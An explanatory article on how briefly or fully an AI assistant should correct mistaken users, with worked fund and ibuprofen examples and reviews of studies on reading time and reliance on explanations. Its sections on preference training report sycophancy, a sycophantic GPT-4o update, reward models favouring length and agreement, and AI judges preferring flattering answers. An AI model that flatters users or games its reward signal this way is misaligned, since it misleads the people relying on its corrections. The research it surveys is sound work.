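# When an AI assistant should disagree briefly and when it should give its full reasons

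## Background: how an assistant can disagree, briefly or at length

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. Users also tell these assistants what they believe, and some of those beliefs are wrong, such as an incorrect sum or date, or a mistaken idea about which medicines are safe to take together. An assistant can fail these users by going along with the mistake, which researchers call sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which the assistant validates a claim when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

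An assistant can disagree in six words or in two hundred, and its designers have to decide which. The choice matters because a correction only helps a user who reads it, and because the assistant is sometimes wrong.

### Three lengths of disagreement

In a bare verdict, the assistant says that the user's claim is wrong and what is right instead, but gives no reason. It includes the right answer because "That's wrong" alone would leave the user with nothing to put in place of the old belief. A one-reason verdict adds the single reason that decides the matter. The full case is the verdict with all the reasons, evidence and caveats the assistant would give if length did not matter.

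Take a user who writes that her fund fell 20% last year and rose 20% this year, so she is back where she started. The bare verdict takes 6 words:

> No, you are still down 4%.

The one-reason verdict takes 20:

> No, you are still down 4%: 100 falls to 80, and 20% of 80 is only 16, which makes 96.

The full case takes 115:

> No, you are still down 4%, because the two percentages apply to different amounts. If you started with 100, the fall took 20% of 100, which is 20, and left 80. The rise added 20% of 80, which is 16, and brought you to 96. Getting from 80 back to 100 takes a 25% rise. A 20% rise followed by a 20% fall also ends at 96. The gap widens with larger swings, so after a 50% fall, only a 100% rise restores the money. This assumes you added and withdrew nothing in between, and it leaves out fees, dividends and tax.

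The 20-word version contains a checkable reason, meaning one the user can confirm with the knowledge and time they have. Anyone who can work out a fifth of 80 can confirm it without trusting the assistant. The other 95 words are true, and the user may not have known the 25% figure, but none of them makes the verdict more certain.

### A correction the user cannot check

The second example is harder. A user takes two medicines for high blood pressure: an ACE inhibitor, which relaxes the blood vessels, and a diuretic, or "water pill", which makes the body shed salt and water. He says, wrongly, that ibuprofen is fine alongside them. Ibuprofen is one of the painkillers called NSAIDs (non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs), and doctors call the three-drug combination the "triple whammy". Healthify's *NSAIDs and blood pressure medicines*, a New Zealand page for patients, explains that the two blood-pressure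 medicines are safe together but that adding an anti-inflammatory can damage the kidneys. *Cautions with other medicines*, from Britain's NHS, asks people on blood-pressure medicines to tell a doctor before they start ibuprofen.

Here the bare verdict takes 14 words:

> No, avoid ibuprofen with those two medicines, and ask a pharmacist about acetaminophen instead.

Acetaminophen, which Europeans call paracetamol, is the alternative suggested in the University of Waterloo's *Combining certain medications with ibuprofen can permanently injure kidneys*. The one-reason verdict adds a sentence and comes to 22 words:

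> No, avoid ibuprofen with those two medicines, and ask a pharmacist about acetaminophen instead. The three drugs together can injure your kidneys.

The full case takes 190:

> No, it's best to avoid ibuprofen with those two medicines and ask a pharmacist about acetaminophen instead. The three drugs together can injure your kidneys. The diuretic reduces the fluid in your bloodstream, the ACE inhibitor widens the small vessels that carry blood out of the kidney's filters, and ibuprofen keeps the vessels that carry blood in from widening, so the filters can lose the pressure they need. In a Japanese study of people on both blood-pressure medicines, adding a painkiller of ibuprofen's type was associated with about twice the rate of sudden kidney injury, though few people in the study took ibuprofen itself. Newer research links the injury mainly to the diuretic and the painkiller, so leaving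 out the ACE inhibitor would not make ibuprofen safe. Naproxen and diclofenac are no safer. A week's use harms few people, but the risk is greatest in the first month, and it is higher for people who are over 65, are dehydrated or have kidney disease. Kidneys usually recover once people stop the painkiller. If you have already taken some and you are passing less urine or your ankles are swelling, that's a reason to call a doctor today.

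The medical evidence supports the warning, but less clearly than the short versions suggest. In *NSAID-Induced acute kidney injury risk in patients on renin-angiotensin system inhibitors*, Kunitsu, Hira and colleagues (2025) used Japanese insurance records to study 41,904 patients who added an NSAID to a diuretic and an ACE inhibitor or a closely related drug. They found 20.0 cases of acute kidney injury per 1,000 patient-years, compared with 9.6 among patients on the two blood-pressure medicines alone. The higher rate is based on only 54 cases because half the patients had a week or less of follow-up. Only 262 patients took ibuprofen, with a combined follow-up of less than eight years, which is far too little to draw conclusions about ibuprofen by itself.

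Other estimates also show a higher risk, though they differ on how much higher. *NSAIDs and Acute Kidney Injury* (2013), from New Zealand's medicines regulator, Medsafe, cites a study in which the painkiller raised the rate by 31% overall and by 82% in the first 30 days. A pooled analysis of more than two million people, cited in *Frequency and Profiles of Drug Combinations Constituting the Triple Whammy in Japan*, found that the risk about doubled. Researchers still disagree about which drug does the damage. In *Drug-specific risks of acute kidney injury associated with triple whammy therapy*, Kunitsu, Abe and colleagues (2026) studied 92,880 patients with kidney injury and compared each patient's periods on and off the drugs. Taking all three drugs was no worse than taking only the diuretic and the NSAID. The familiar three-part mechanism in the full case may therefore overstate the ACE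 inhibitor's role, but the advice to this user stays the same.

He can't confirm any of this himself. He could sensibly look the warning up on Healthify, but then he would be trusting Healthify instead of the assistant, and he still would not be following the reason as the investor can follow hers. If he gets it wrong, he may lose kidney function.

### Keeping the reasons one step away

An assistant can also give a layered answer, with a first layer that stands alone and further reasons available through a click or a follow-up question. For the ibuprofen user, the first layer could be the 22-word version, with a button beneath it labelled "Why, and what if I have already taken some?" that opens the other 168 words. The first layer must include the warning, so that a user who never presses the button still knows what to do.

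An on-request explanation is one that the assistant shows only if the user asks for it. The text behind the button is one example. Without a button, an assistant can give the investor the six-word reply and explain the arithmetic if she types "why?"

### How preference training works, and what it rewards

Much of an assistant's manner comes from preference training, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a separate reward model, which scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. The assistant then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A penalty limits how far the assistant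 drifts from the model it started as. Some developers use AI judges in place of people, and some methods learn directly from the comparisons, without a reward model.

The score is a crude stand-in for what people want. A reward model learns whatever tended to separate the winning answers from the losing ones, including traits that merely accompany quality, such as length. Raters find complex answers hard to judge, as Wang and colleagues note, and may mistake a long answer for a thorough one. Some may not read both answers carefully. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, warns that voters may go by length, tone or formatting. Scoring an answer partly by its length is called length bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested for it by rewriting answers to be wordier while trying to keep everything else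 the same. Reward models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time.

Agreement can raise a reply's score in the same way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, took factual questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. According to their mathematical analysis, training shifts the assistant towards whatever is over-represented among the high-scoring replies, so harder training increases agreement where agreement scores better and correction where correction scores better. If the original model almost never goes along with a particular mistake, training has little agreement to amplify.

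The evidence that preference training teaches flattery is mixed. Correction came out ahead on most of Shapira and colleagues' questions. The human choices used in training also favour agreement less than people often suppose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded answers in three collections of human comparisons, then counted how often people preferred the more agreeable answer and how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The more agreeable answer led by 10.6 percentage points among paid crowdworkers, by 8.6 among visitors to the public site Chatbot Arena, and by 1.5 in a collection from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the lead was often largest where the user was right. The more agreeable answer sometimes led where the user was wrong, too. On false claims about morals and personal relations, it led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while the less agreeable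 answer was slightly ahead in the five-country collection.

AI judges may favor sycophantic answers more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version of an answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Their test used only 100 opinionated questions, but the gap is wide.

Training can also make an assistant too agreeable by accident. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training signal, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes its explanation that this weakened the main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". More recent figures suggest that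 sycophancy is uncommon overall but concentrated in certain subjects. In a passage that the blogger Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic reported sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The share was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

Pressure to agree with users and to give long answers works against a reply like "No, you are still down 4%," which contradicts the user and is short. An assistant under this pressure may agree when it should not, and when it does disagree, it may bury the correction in explanation.

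### Overreliance, and what reasons are for

So far the assistant has been right and the user wrong. Suppose instead that the investor correctly says a 25% rise makes up for a 20% fall, and the assistant tells her that 20% is enough. If she accepts this, that is overreliance, which means accepting the assistant's answer when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly wider definition, which also covers handing over decisions that one ought to keep. It treats overreliance as a behavior and trust as a feeling. A user who doubts an answer may still go along with it to save time. The opposite failure is underreliance, as when the ibuprofen user dismisses a correct warning and takes the tablets anyway.

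The argument for giving reasons is that they let people catch mistakes. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) holds that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. For example, if an AI system reports only that a maze has a way out, the user must trust it or solve the maze herself, but if it draws the path, she can trace it in seconds. The investor's 20-word answer is similarly easy to check, but the account of blood flow in the kidney is not, at least for a layperson. Fok and Weld treat verifiability as a matter of degree that depends partly on who is checking, and a pharmacist could probably judge the same account at a glance.

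However, reasons take time to read, and many users will only skim them. They can also persuade without informing. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict students' results or strangers' incomes with an AI system's help. Written explanations made people follow the system more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and their decisions were no more accurate than when they saw only the prediction. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people exam problems too hard for them to solve and likewise called the usual one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative". But the answers people accepted were wrong slightly less often when they came with an argument in favour (43.9%) than when they came alone (47.3%), though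 with 25 people in each group, this difference could easily be chance.

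## Estimating how much of an explanation people read

A reason can help or mislead only the people who read it, so before choosing between 20 words and 190, a designer needs a rough estimate of how many words users will read.

### Reading time sets a ceiling

Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute, below the 300 that psychologists had long quoted. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, and people reading English as a second language are slower than native readers.

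At the average reading speed, 300 words take 76 seconds to read. The table gives the times for the fund and ibuprofen answers, rounded to the nearest second.

| Answer | Words | At 238 words a minute | At 175 | At 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund, bare verdict | 6 | 2 s | 2 s | 1 s |
| Fund, one-reason verdict | 20 | 5 s | 7 s | 4 s |
| Fund, full case | 115 | 29 s | 39 s | 23 s |
| Ibuprofen, bare verdict | 14 | 4 s | 5 s | 3 s |
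| Ibuprofen, one-reason verdict | 22 | 6 s | 8 s | 4 s |
| Ibuprofen, full case | 190 | 48 s | 65 s | 38 s |

Checking a reason takes longer than reading it, so the investor will need more than five seconds if she works out a fifth of 80 herself.

The same arithmetic works in reverse. An average reader gets through about four words a second, so a designer who knows how long an explanation stayed on the screen can estimate the largest share of it that a user is likely to have read:

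> share read = 4 × seconds on screen ÷ words in the explanation

Anything above 1 counts as the whole text. A user who looks at the 190-word ibuprofen answer for 12 seconds has time to read about 48 words, or a quarter of it. The true share is often lower, because people spend some of those seconds thinking or looking at something else. Someone who skims can cover more words. Brysbaert reviews older estimates of reading speed, including one of 650 words a minute for scanning, when a person is looking only for a particular word. Even at that speed, the ibuprofen answer takes 18 seconds.

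### People look longer when the AI contradicts them

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had planned to compare how much people trust different kinds of explanation, but they found that many participants had hardly looked at the explanations.

The study's 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, a participant saw a table of grades and background facts, made a first prediction, saw an AI system's suggestion, and made a final prediction. One group saw only the suggestion. The other three also saw which facts had weighed most in the AI's prediction, presented as colored highlighting, a bar chart or text. The sample text in the paper is about 270 words long, which would take an average reader 68 seconds to read.

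Participants took a median of 5.9 seconds to make their final decision, and in 44.8% of cases they spent less than 5 seconds on the explanation. The median covers all four groups, including the one with no explanation, so it understates how long people spent with the text. In the study's statistical model, people with a written explanation took 4.0 times as long as people with none. Given the model's baseline of 4 seconds, that is roughly 16 seconds when the AI disagreed with the participant and 9 when it agreed. An average reader could cover about a quarter of the sample text in 16 seconds and an eighth in 9. These figures are rough because the time also varied with how long people took to make their first choice.

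In one of the explanations, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the answer that went against both the data and the AI's suggestion. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow it.

In every one of these trials, the AI agreed with the participant's first choice, that choice was correct, and the case was the easiest of the set. Participants therefore had little reason to read on, so these results aren't enough to conclude that almost nobody reads explanations. Some participants may also have seen the instruction and ignored it, since obeying meant submitting an answer they believed was wrong.

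Throughout the study, participants spent only 0.54 times as long on the final decision when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. The 87% figure therefore probably exaggerates how much users would miss when an assistant corrects them. They are likely to be most attentive then, although 16 seconds is still far short of 68.

### What changed people's minds

When the AI disagreed, participants switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. A written explanation multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 compared with no explanation, and a bar chart multiplied them by 4.9. Highlighting had no clear effect, although it carried the same information. The estimates are imprecise, and the multiplier for text could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22. People who had taken longer over their first choice were less likely to switch. Time spent on the AI's suggestion had no clear effect on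 switching.

The text was the most persuasive format, yet most participants probably did not have time to read much of it, so long explanations may not work by informing people. Spillner and colleagues wonder whether people respond more to the presence of an explanation than to its content, as they may when a chatbot lists sources they don't open.

The text also did little to help newcomers tell good advice from bad. Among people with no previous experience of AI, those who saw text switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. These are simple comparisons within small groups, but the newcomers' results are what one would expect if they accepted the argument without examining it.

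Participants who made their final choice in under 2 seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than 20 seconds, probably because easy cases needed less time. A short viewing time is good evidence that a user has not read 270 words, but these results give little reason to think the user decided badly.

### The end of an answer gets the least attention

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze of 59 people asking chatbots about topics they had chosen. They collected the data to train reward models. On average, people gave more attention to the early part of an answer. They soon reached the end of short answers and went back over what they had read, but when an answer was long, they spent more of their time near the beginning and advanced more slowly.

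People varied widely around the averages. Some read steadily to the end, and some stopped partway and returned to earlier text. Others barely read the answer at all, even though the researchers had required everyone to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and had removed 24 workers in their quality checks. An ordinary product has no such filter, so the share of people who barely read may well be higher there.

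Paid raters also leave parts of answers unread. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people compared pairs of chatbot answers that averaged about 136 words each. The text was blurred until they moved the mouse over it. The instructions asked them to read both answers carefully, but they paused on about 55% of the words. They rarely skipped words near the beginning of an answer but skipped more and more as it went on, especially in the answer they later rejected.

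The 55% figure does not mean that people missed the other 45%, because readers spend almost no time on words like "a" and "the". Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, used a laboratory eye-tracker to follow 24 well-educated readers through answers averaging only 58 words. The readers' eyes never settled on about half the words. But Brysbaert quotes a rough estimate that readers see seven or eight letters clearly each time their eyes pause, and the words in these answers averaged fewer than five letters. People can therefore take in a short word while looking at the one next to it.

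The decline towards the end is better evidence that people left text unread, since small words are presumably about as common in the last sentence as in the first. The full case on ibuprofen ends with the advice to call a doctor about swollen ankles or reduced urine. This is the most urgent information for someone who has already taken the tablets, but it comes where a reader is most likely to have stopped.

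### Enough time to read is not enough to catch a mistake

Some people do spend enough time on an answer to read all of it. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. The assistant's answers were about 200 words long, which takes about 50 seconds to read. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Those participants then spent an average of 55.0 seconds reviewing each answer, while the others spent 80.7 seconds.

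Both averages are long enough for someone to read the whole answer, but the conditions encouraged careful reading. The interface kept everyone on the answer for at least 20 seconds, and the instructions asked people to compare the answer with a list of requirements beside it. A few slow readers can also raise an average even when many others read quickly.

Even so, participants often missed mistakes. Two of the three answers each person saw broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a two-week installation when the deadline was one week. When people wrote down what they wanted changed, they named the mistake in only 38% of the faulty answers if the assistant had asked no questions, and in 30% if it had. The difference could be due to chance, but both figures are low, which shows that people can spend enough time to read every word of an answer and still fail to check it against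 what they need.

Long answers may also leave people more confused. In *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) studied 1,718 occasions when students on an undergraduate AI course were still confused after a chatbot tutor's reply, and examined the tutor's next reply and the student's response to it. Each additional 100 words in that next reply was associated with 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding and 10% higher odds that the student was confused again. Students showed understanding after 16.2% of the shortest quarter of replies and 6.1% of the longest quarter. The median reply was 439 words, which takes nearly two minutes to read.

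The researchers did not control the length of the replies, so they cannot say that length caused the confusion. A difficult problem may confuse the student and also lead the tutor to write a longer reply. Their measure of understanding is also loose, because it includes students who moved to a new topic without complaint, which a student who had given up would also do. The results are consistent with students getting lost in long replies, but establishing that would take an experiment with randomly assigned lengths.

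### What repetition does

A user who reads the first long correction may not read the fiftieth. There is little evidence on this for chatbots, but hospitals have long had a similar problem. Prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations, and doctors can dismiss many of the warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study in which doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. For drug-allergy alerts, *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* cites an override rate of 86.3%, which had risen over time. A meta-analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), also starts from the observation that prescribers override most interaction alerts.

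When people dismiss alerts, researchers often blame alert fatigue, which comes from seeing too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two possible causes. Doctors may have too much work and too many useless alerts to sort from the useful ones, or they may stop responding to an alert they have seen many times. Both the number of alerts and their repetition seem to matter. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit, and by a further 10% when the share of repeated alerts rose by 5%.

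A doctor who overrides an alert may have read it and correctly judged that it did not apply. Researchers have no well-defined criteria for deciding when alert fatigue is present (Ray and Wilson, 2026). *Using shared clinical decision support* describes a medical center where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, so overriding most of them was sensible. But a doctor who has learned to dismiss alerts may also dismiss one that matters. The center cut the number of alerts by 75%, and doctors accepted more of those that remained.

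*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes another hospital, which sorted its alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged and warnings stopped 54.2%, but reminders had almost no effect, stopping only 1%. The force of the alert explains only part of the difference, because more serious problems generally went to the higher levels.

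Unlike these doctors, chatbot users asked a question and want the answer, so they may tire more slowly. Still, if an assistant ends every answer with the same advice to consult a professional, its users will probably learn to skip the ending, even when the advice is urgent.

### A procedure for one's own product

Viewing times vary too much between studies for a designer to rely on a single figure. Participants spent a few seconds on explanations in one experiment and over a minute in another, depending on the task and what the researchers asked them to do. A team can make its own estimate from ordinary usage logs and a short quiz.

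1. Count the words in a typical explanation and work out the reading time at 238 words a minute. If many users read in a second language, repeat the calculation at 175 or lower.

2. Record how long each explanation stays visible. Start the clock when the first word appears, because people begin reading while the assistant is still writing, and pause it when the user switches to another window. Keep corrections separate from answers that agree with the user, since people may look at corrections for almost twice as long.

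3. Convert each viewing time into a share before taking an average. Suppose five users look at the 190-word ibuprofen answer for 3, 6, 12, 20 and 90 seconds. They could have read about 6%, 13%, 25%, 42% and 100% of it, for an average of 37%. Averaging the times first gives 26 seconds and suggests a share of 55%, which is too high because the user who stayed for 90 seconds had time to spare.

4. If the answer is longer than the screen, record how far users scroll. Chang and colleagues found that the mouse follows the gaze closely in long answers, where people have to scroll, but only weakly in short ones. Mouse position is therefore a poor guide to how people read a three-line reply.

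5. If the reasons sit behind a button, multiply the result by the share of users who press it.

These steps give the share that people had time to read. To learn what they took in, the team has to ask them. Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) developed a method that would suit this in *TraceMind*. They had 62 people write an announcement or a roommate advertisement with a chatbot's help. Software then split each text into single facts and turned them into four-option multiple-choice questions, such as when an event started or which amenities an apartment had. The writers answered 74.2% of the questions correctly. Random guessing would get a quarter right, so they probably knew about 66% of the facts. They had spent an average of 22 minutes on these texts, and someone glancing at a chatbot's explanation is likely to retain less.

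Going back to a passage or editing it was a better sign that people had taken it in than how long it was on screen. Among facts that had been visible for a long time, people recognized 81.8% of those they had worked with actively and 75.3% of the rest. Asking users whether they understood is useful but not sufficient, because 12.3% of the answers people felt confident about were wrong.

A quiz on an assistant's explanation should include facts from the beginning, middle and end, so that the team can see where people stop reading. Some people should take the quiz without seeing the explanation. Their score shows how much users already knew or could have guessed, so only what readers score above that counts as learned from the text.

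The team should also assign short and long versions of the same correction at random. Otherwise, as with the tutoring data, it won't be able to separate the effect of a long answer from that of a hard question. The test is worth repeating with the same users after a few months, when the way the assistant corrects them is no longer new.

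## Checking whether reasons lead to better decisions than a bare verdict

The part of an explanation that people do read may help them decide, or it may only make them more willing to agree. Researchers separate the two effects by showing people a mix of right and wrong AI answers, with and without reasons, and counting how often they accept the right ones and the wrong ones. Reasons that only persuade lead people to accept more of both, while reasons that inform should lead them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

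In these experiments, the AI's answer without reasons stands in for a bare verdict. The match is imperfect because most participants had not said what they believed, so the answer did not always contradict them.

### Laypeople followed explained advice more, right or wrong

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or an ordinary mole. Each person judged 12 images with and without help from an image-recognition system, which classified 10 correctly and 2 incorrectly. One group saw only the system's prediction and its confidence. Another also saw a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that can interpret images. Two more groups saw heat maps or similar photographs.

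Of the four formats, the written explanation raised people's accuracy the most when the prediction was right and lowered it the most when the prediction was wrong. A correct prediction raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on its own and by 13.4 points with the explanation. A wrong one lowered accuracy by 14.6 points on its own and by 21.1 points with the explanation.

In the second pair of figures, the falls in accuracy come from people who gave up a correct view when the AI disagreed with them. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who was right about an image that the AI got wrong must have disagreed with it. If unaided answers to these images were right about 70% of the time, as they were overall, then roughly three in ten of the people who were right accepted the AI's wrong answer when it came with an explanation, and two in ten accepted it without one.

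Across right and wrong predictions, the written explanation raised accuracy by 7.7 points and the bare prediction raised it by 4.8, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanation had the larger gain because the AI was right five times out of six. How to weigh the benefit against the harm depends on how often an assistant is right, and the next section gives a rule for this.

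GPT-4V had to explain predictions that another system had already made, so it gave reasons for the wrong ones too. It rarely invented features. More often, it applied a loose criterion to something partly visible, as when it wrote of a harmless mole that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A layperson can see in the photograph that the mole is lopsided, but probably doesn't know how lopsided a harmless mole can be, and so can't check whether its shape is a sign of cancer.

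### People wanted to ask less once they had an explanation

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people obscure factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, participants saw one answer from a fictional assistant, with or without a one-paragraph explanation that the researchers had produced with GPT-4o.

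People accepted 67.2% of right answers given without an explanation and 78.2% of those given with one. For wrong answers, the rates were 78.2% and 82.8%. People accepted wrong answers more often because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. This makes the experiment more relevant to corrections, since the right answer often went against what people would have guessed.

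Explanations also made people less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question. After a right answer, 71.4% said they would probably ask one if they had seen no explanation, compared with 28.2% if they had seen one. After a wrong answer, the share fell almost as much, from 65.3% to 27.6%. This partly saves people time, because they don't need to ask for reasons they already have. But follow-up questions can also reveal mistakes, so asking fewer of them after a wrong answer gives people fewer chances to find the error.

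By contrast, source links without an explanation raised acceptance of right answers to 73.4% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%, even though people clicked the links only about 28% of the time. When a wrong answer came with both links and an explanation, acceptance was 76.9%.

Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For example, the wrong answer to the Brazil question was "yes", but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Such contradictions helped people reject wrong answers, which they accepted less often than wrong answers with consistent explanations or no explanation.

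Participants rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost equally, at 5.52 and 5.51 on a seven-point scale. Training a reward model on such ratings would not teach it to distinguish sound arguments from merely plausible ones.

Palod and colleagues found a similar pattern with their exam problems. A one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0%, but also raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%. When the explanation gave arguments for and against the answer, people accepted 67.7% of right answers and 46.9% of wrong ones. The researchers call this the only format that raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, but by their own figures a summary of the model's reasoning also did both, to a lesser degree (66.0% and 51.0%). People rated the one-sided explanation helpful more often than the two-sided one (83.0%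 vs. 72.4%). The groups were small enough that chance could account for much of this.

### Physicians gained little from explanations in one study and more in another

In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care physicians to name the skin disease in a photograph, typing the diagnosis instead of choosing from two options. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7.

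*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. They did on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with the explanation lowering physicians' performance by as much as 20.7 points or raising it by as much as 4.4. They contain no sign that the explanation helped, but they don't establish that it did harm.

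Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy in any format, which Xu and colleagues attribute to expertise. However, people who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. If a physician didn't recognize a disease and copied the AI's wrong diagnosis, the score didn't change, because the physician's own answer would also have been wrong. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative. The share of people who were right only when the AI was right was about 7 percentage points higher among the students. This measure still counts anyone who could not diagnose the difficult images alone, whether or not they trusted the AI.

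It may also matter whether people make their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Some participants saw the AI's prediction before making their own diagnosis. Among physicians with written explanations, this led to a 19-point rise in the share who were right only when the AI was right. A user who tells an assistant that ibuprofen is safe has already committed to an answer, which may protect him somewhat if the assistant is wrong.

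A study of radiologists appears to support giving long explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and one or two scans. Some worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a "standard" answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with comments, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. The step-by-step group was 12.2 points more accurate than the group without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than the standard group.

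The 7.2-point result is fragile. Its plausible range runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, and the two groups had only 23 and 24 radiologists. The comparison is also closer to one between a short explanation and a full one than to a test of reasons against no reasons, because the standard answers could include a brief rationale. They averaged 63 words, while the step-by-step answers averaged 189. In the paper's example, the standard answer for a patient with eye cancer mentions the mass in her eye and the signs that the disease had spread.

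The step-by-step output was also more accurate, with the right diagnosis for 16 of the 20 patients (80%) against 15 (75%) for the standard output. About 90% of radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right, and 25–30% did when it was wrong, so at most 70–75% can have been right in those cases. By a rough calculation, the one extra correct output could therefore account for between 1 and 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

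Spitzer and colleagues ran several checks of their own, with mixed results:

- When they adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the step-by-step group still did better, with about 1.7 times the odds of a right diagnosis.
- When they kept only the patients for whom all the outputs were right or all were wrong, the step-by-step group scored 94.0% and the standard group 89.6%, and the effect was no longer significant. This check leaves out patients for whom the choice of output may have mattered most.
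- When they adjusted for the time taken and for the length of the outputs and of the radiologists' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. That figure is hard to interpret, because length is part of what distinguishes the two formats.

Step-by-step reasons did not make radiologists better at noticing GPT-4's mistakes than the standard output did. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasons. With the standard output, they followed it 30.6% of the time when the explanation was also wrong and 25.0% when the explanation was correct. The researchers believe that step-by-step reasons helped radiologists notice mistakes, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. That list was the longest output, at 209 words, and radiologists who read it were not significantly more accurate than those with no AI.

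### Explanations of logic questions helped people catch mistakes

The clearest case of reasons informing people comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Participants, 20 in each group, answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right about 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%. Those who also saw an explanation by GPT-5 scored 72.5%, higher than the AI's own score.

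The explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the answer alone found the right answer 27.5% of the time, and those who also saw the explanation did so 47.5% of the time, still less than half. The paper reports identical test results for overall accuracy and for corrected mistakes, which looks like a copying error, so the gain in overall accuracy is the safer finding.

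The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation in words or a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer and rose only after the explanation.

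In a second puzzle experiment, people who read explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes. This was the lowest rate of the four kinds of help, although the differences could have been due to chance.

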